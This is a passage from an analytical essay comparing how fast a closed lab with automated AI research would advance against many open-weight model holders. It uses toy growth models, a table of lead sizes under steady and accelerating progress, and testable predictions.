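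Small experiments would help the holders if their results carried over to large models, but the evidence on this is mixed. The Muon optimizer did carry over, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that pretraining methods have improved faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times). In an extreme version of this dependence on scale, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing unless T also increases.

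The gap between large and small models may have another cause. Labs have been scaling up, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best at small sizes, but thousands of holders with small budgets would have good reason to. If such methods exist, many agents with a few GPUs each could plausibly find them. This is probably the strongest argument for the memo's view.

Chan and colleagues also point out that training runs can last three months or more, and that running more copies of a model does not directly shorten them. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly post-training the same model, though it is unclear how far that can go.

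### The lab's head start

A closed lab can use a new model in its own research before it sells access. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind closed ones on general tests. The consequences of that delay depend on whether progress is steady.

Suppose first that the lab makes one month of progress every month and that comparable weights become public four months later. The lab is then always four months of progress ahead. If efficiency triples in a year, that lead is worth a factor of 1.4.

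The holders' own work in the meantime changes this only a little. At λ = 0.5, a thousand holders who share everything progress at 0.32 of the lab's speed. If no new weights came out for another four months, they would add 1.3 months of progress while the lab added four, so they would go from four months behind to 6.7. If nine-tenths of their work were duplicated, they would be 7.6 months behind, and a lone holder would be almost exactly eight months behind. The next release would bring all of them back to four.

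For the accelerating case, Chan and colleagues supply a rate. If returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months. A year's progress would then take about five weeks. Suppose the pace climbs smoothly, so that it is 10^(t/18) times today's after t months, and weights still become public four months late. From the fourth month on, the lab's lead, in months of progress at today's pace, is

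(18 / ln 10) × (10^(t/18) − 10^((t−4)/18))

| Months since the lab automated its research | Lab's pace | Lead under steady progress | Lead under accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 4 | 15 |
| 18 | 10 | 4 | 31 |

After 18 months, the public weights are still only four months old, but in those four months the lab has made as much progress as it would ordinarily make in 31. Its efficiency lead has grown from a factor of 1.4 to about 18, which someone tracking only the lag in months would miss.

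The table assumes that whoever releases the weights accelerates just as the closed lab did, four months behind, which favors the holders. If the public side stayed at today's pace, the lead after 18 months would be 56 months of progress, and the lag would have grown from four months to ten. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that fairly small differences in skill between developers could lead to large gaps. This is Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it doesn't require a small team or a secret insight.

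If the acceleration stalled and the lab's pace fell back to 1 after month 18, weights released four months later would bring the lead back down to four months. The larger lead would be temporary, but the lab or a government could use it to do something that others can't undo. Chan and colleagues worry about this in military competition, where a modest lead could become decisive, though they also note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

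If the lab's current weights leaked, the thousand sharing holders would start level with the lab. But the lab would still have its chips, and under steady progress the holders would fall 2.7 months behind over the next four months.

### Predictions and what would count against them

If someone releases a research-capable model, outsiders will probably make it cheaper to run and more reliable at research within weeks. This prediction is wrong if, three months after the release, no outsider's version outperforms the developer's own on new research tasks, given the same software and budget.

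Broad ability will probably still depend on funded labs. An outside derivative that beat the developer's next version on private tests in several unrelated fields, without new pretraining, would be strong evidence against this. A single case could be due to luck or a weak lab, but those would be unlikely to explain two cases from different groups.

If the holders mostly run copies of the same few models, adding more of them should help much less than proportionally. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and seeing how far they get. Ten times as many agents should make about 3.2 times as much progress if λ is 0.5, and 1.6 times as much if it is 0.2. If they made eight or nine times as much, the toy model would greatly understate the benefit of adding agents. The experiment should also vary the models. If a mixed group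 did much better than a uniform one, the gap would show how much shared habits limit progress.

If computing power for experiments is the main limit, methods that small groups find with agents will rarely reach leading models. If groups with a few dozen GPUs produced several new methods on the scale of Muon within a year, and funded labs adopted all of them, that would be strong evidence that computing power is not the main limit.

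If software feedback stays below the threshold, the gap between closed and open-weight models should stay near four months and 8 index points. If the gap kept widening in points for a year but stayed the same in months, that would suggest the leaders were accelerating, especially if they had not bought chips any faster than before.

If the leaders cross the threshold, one or a few of them should pull ahead, and released weights should matter less each month. The strongest evidence against this would be a year in which closed labs credibly reported that their models did most of the research, outsiders confirmed that progress had sped up, and open-weight models still closed the gap in points. That would support Hanson's side of the 2008 debate much more strongly than anything since the LLaMA leak has.
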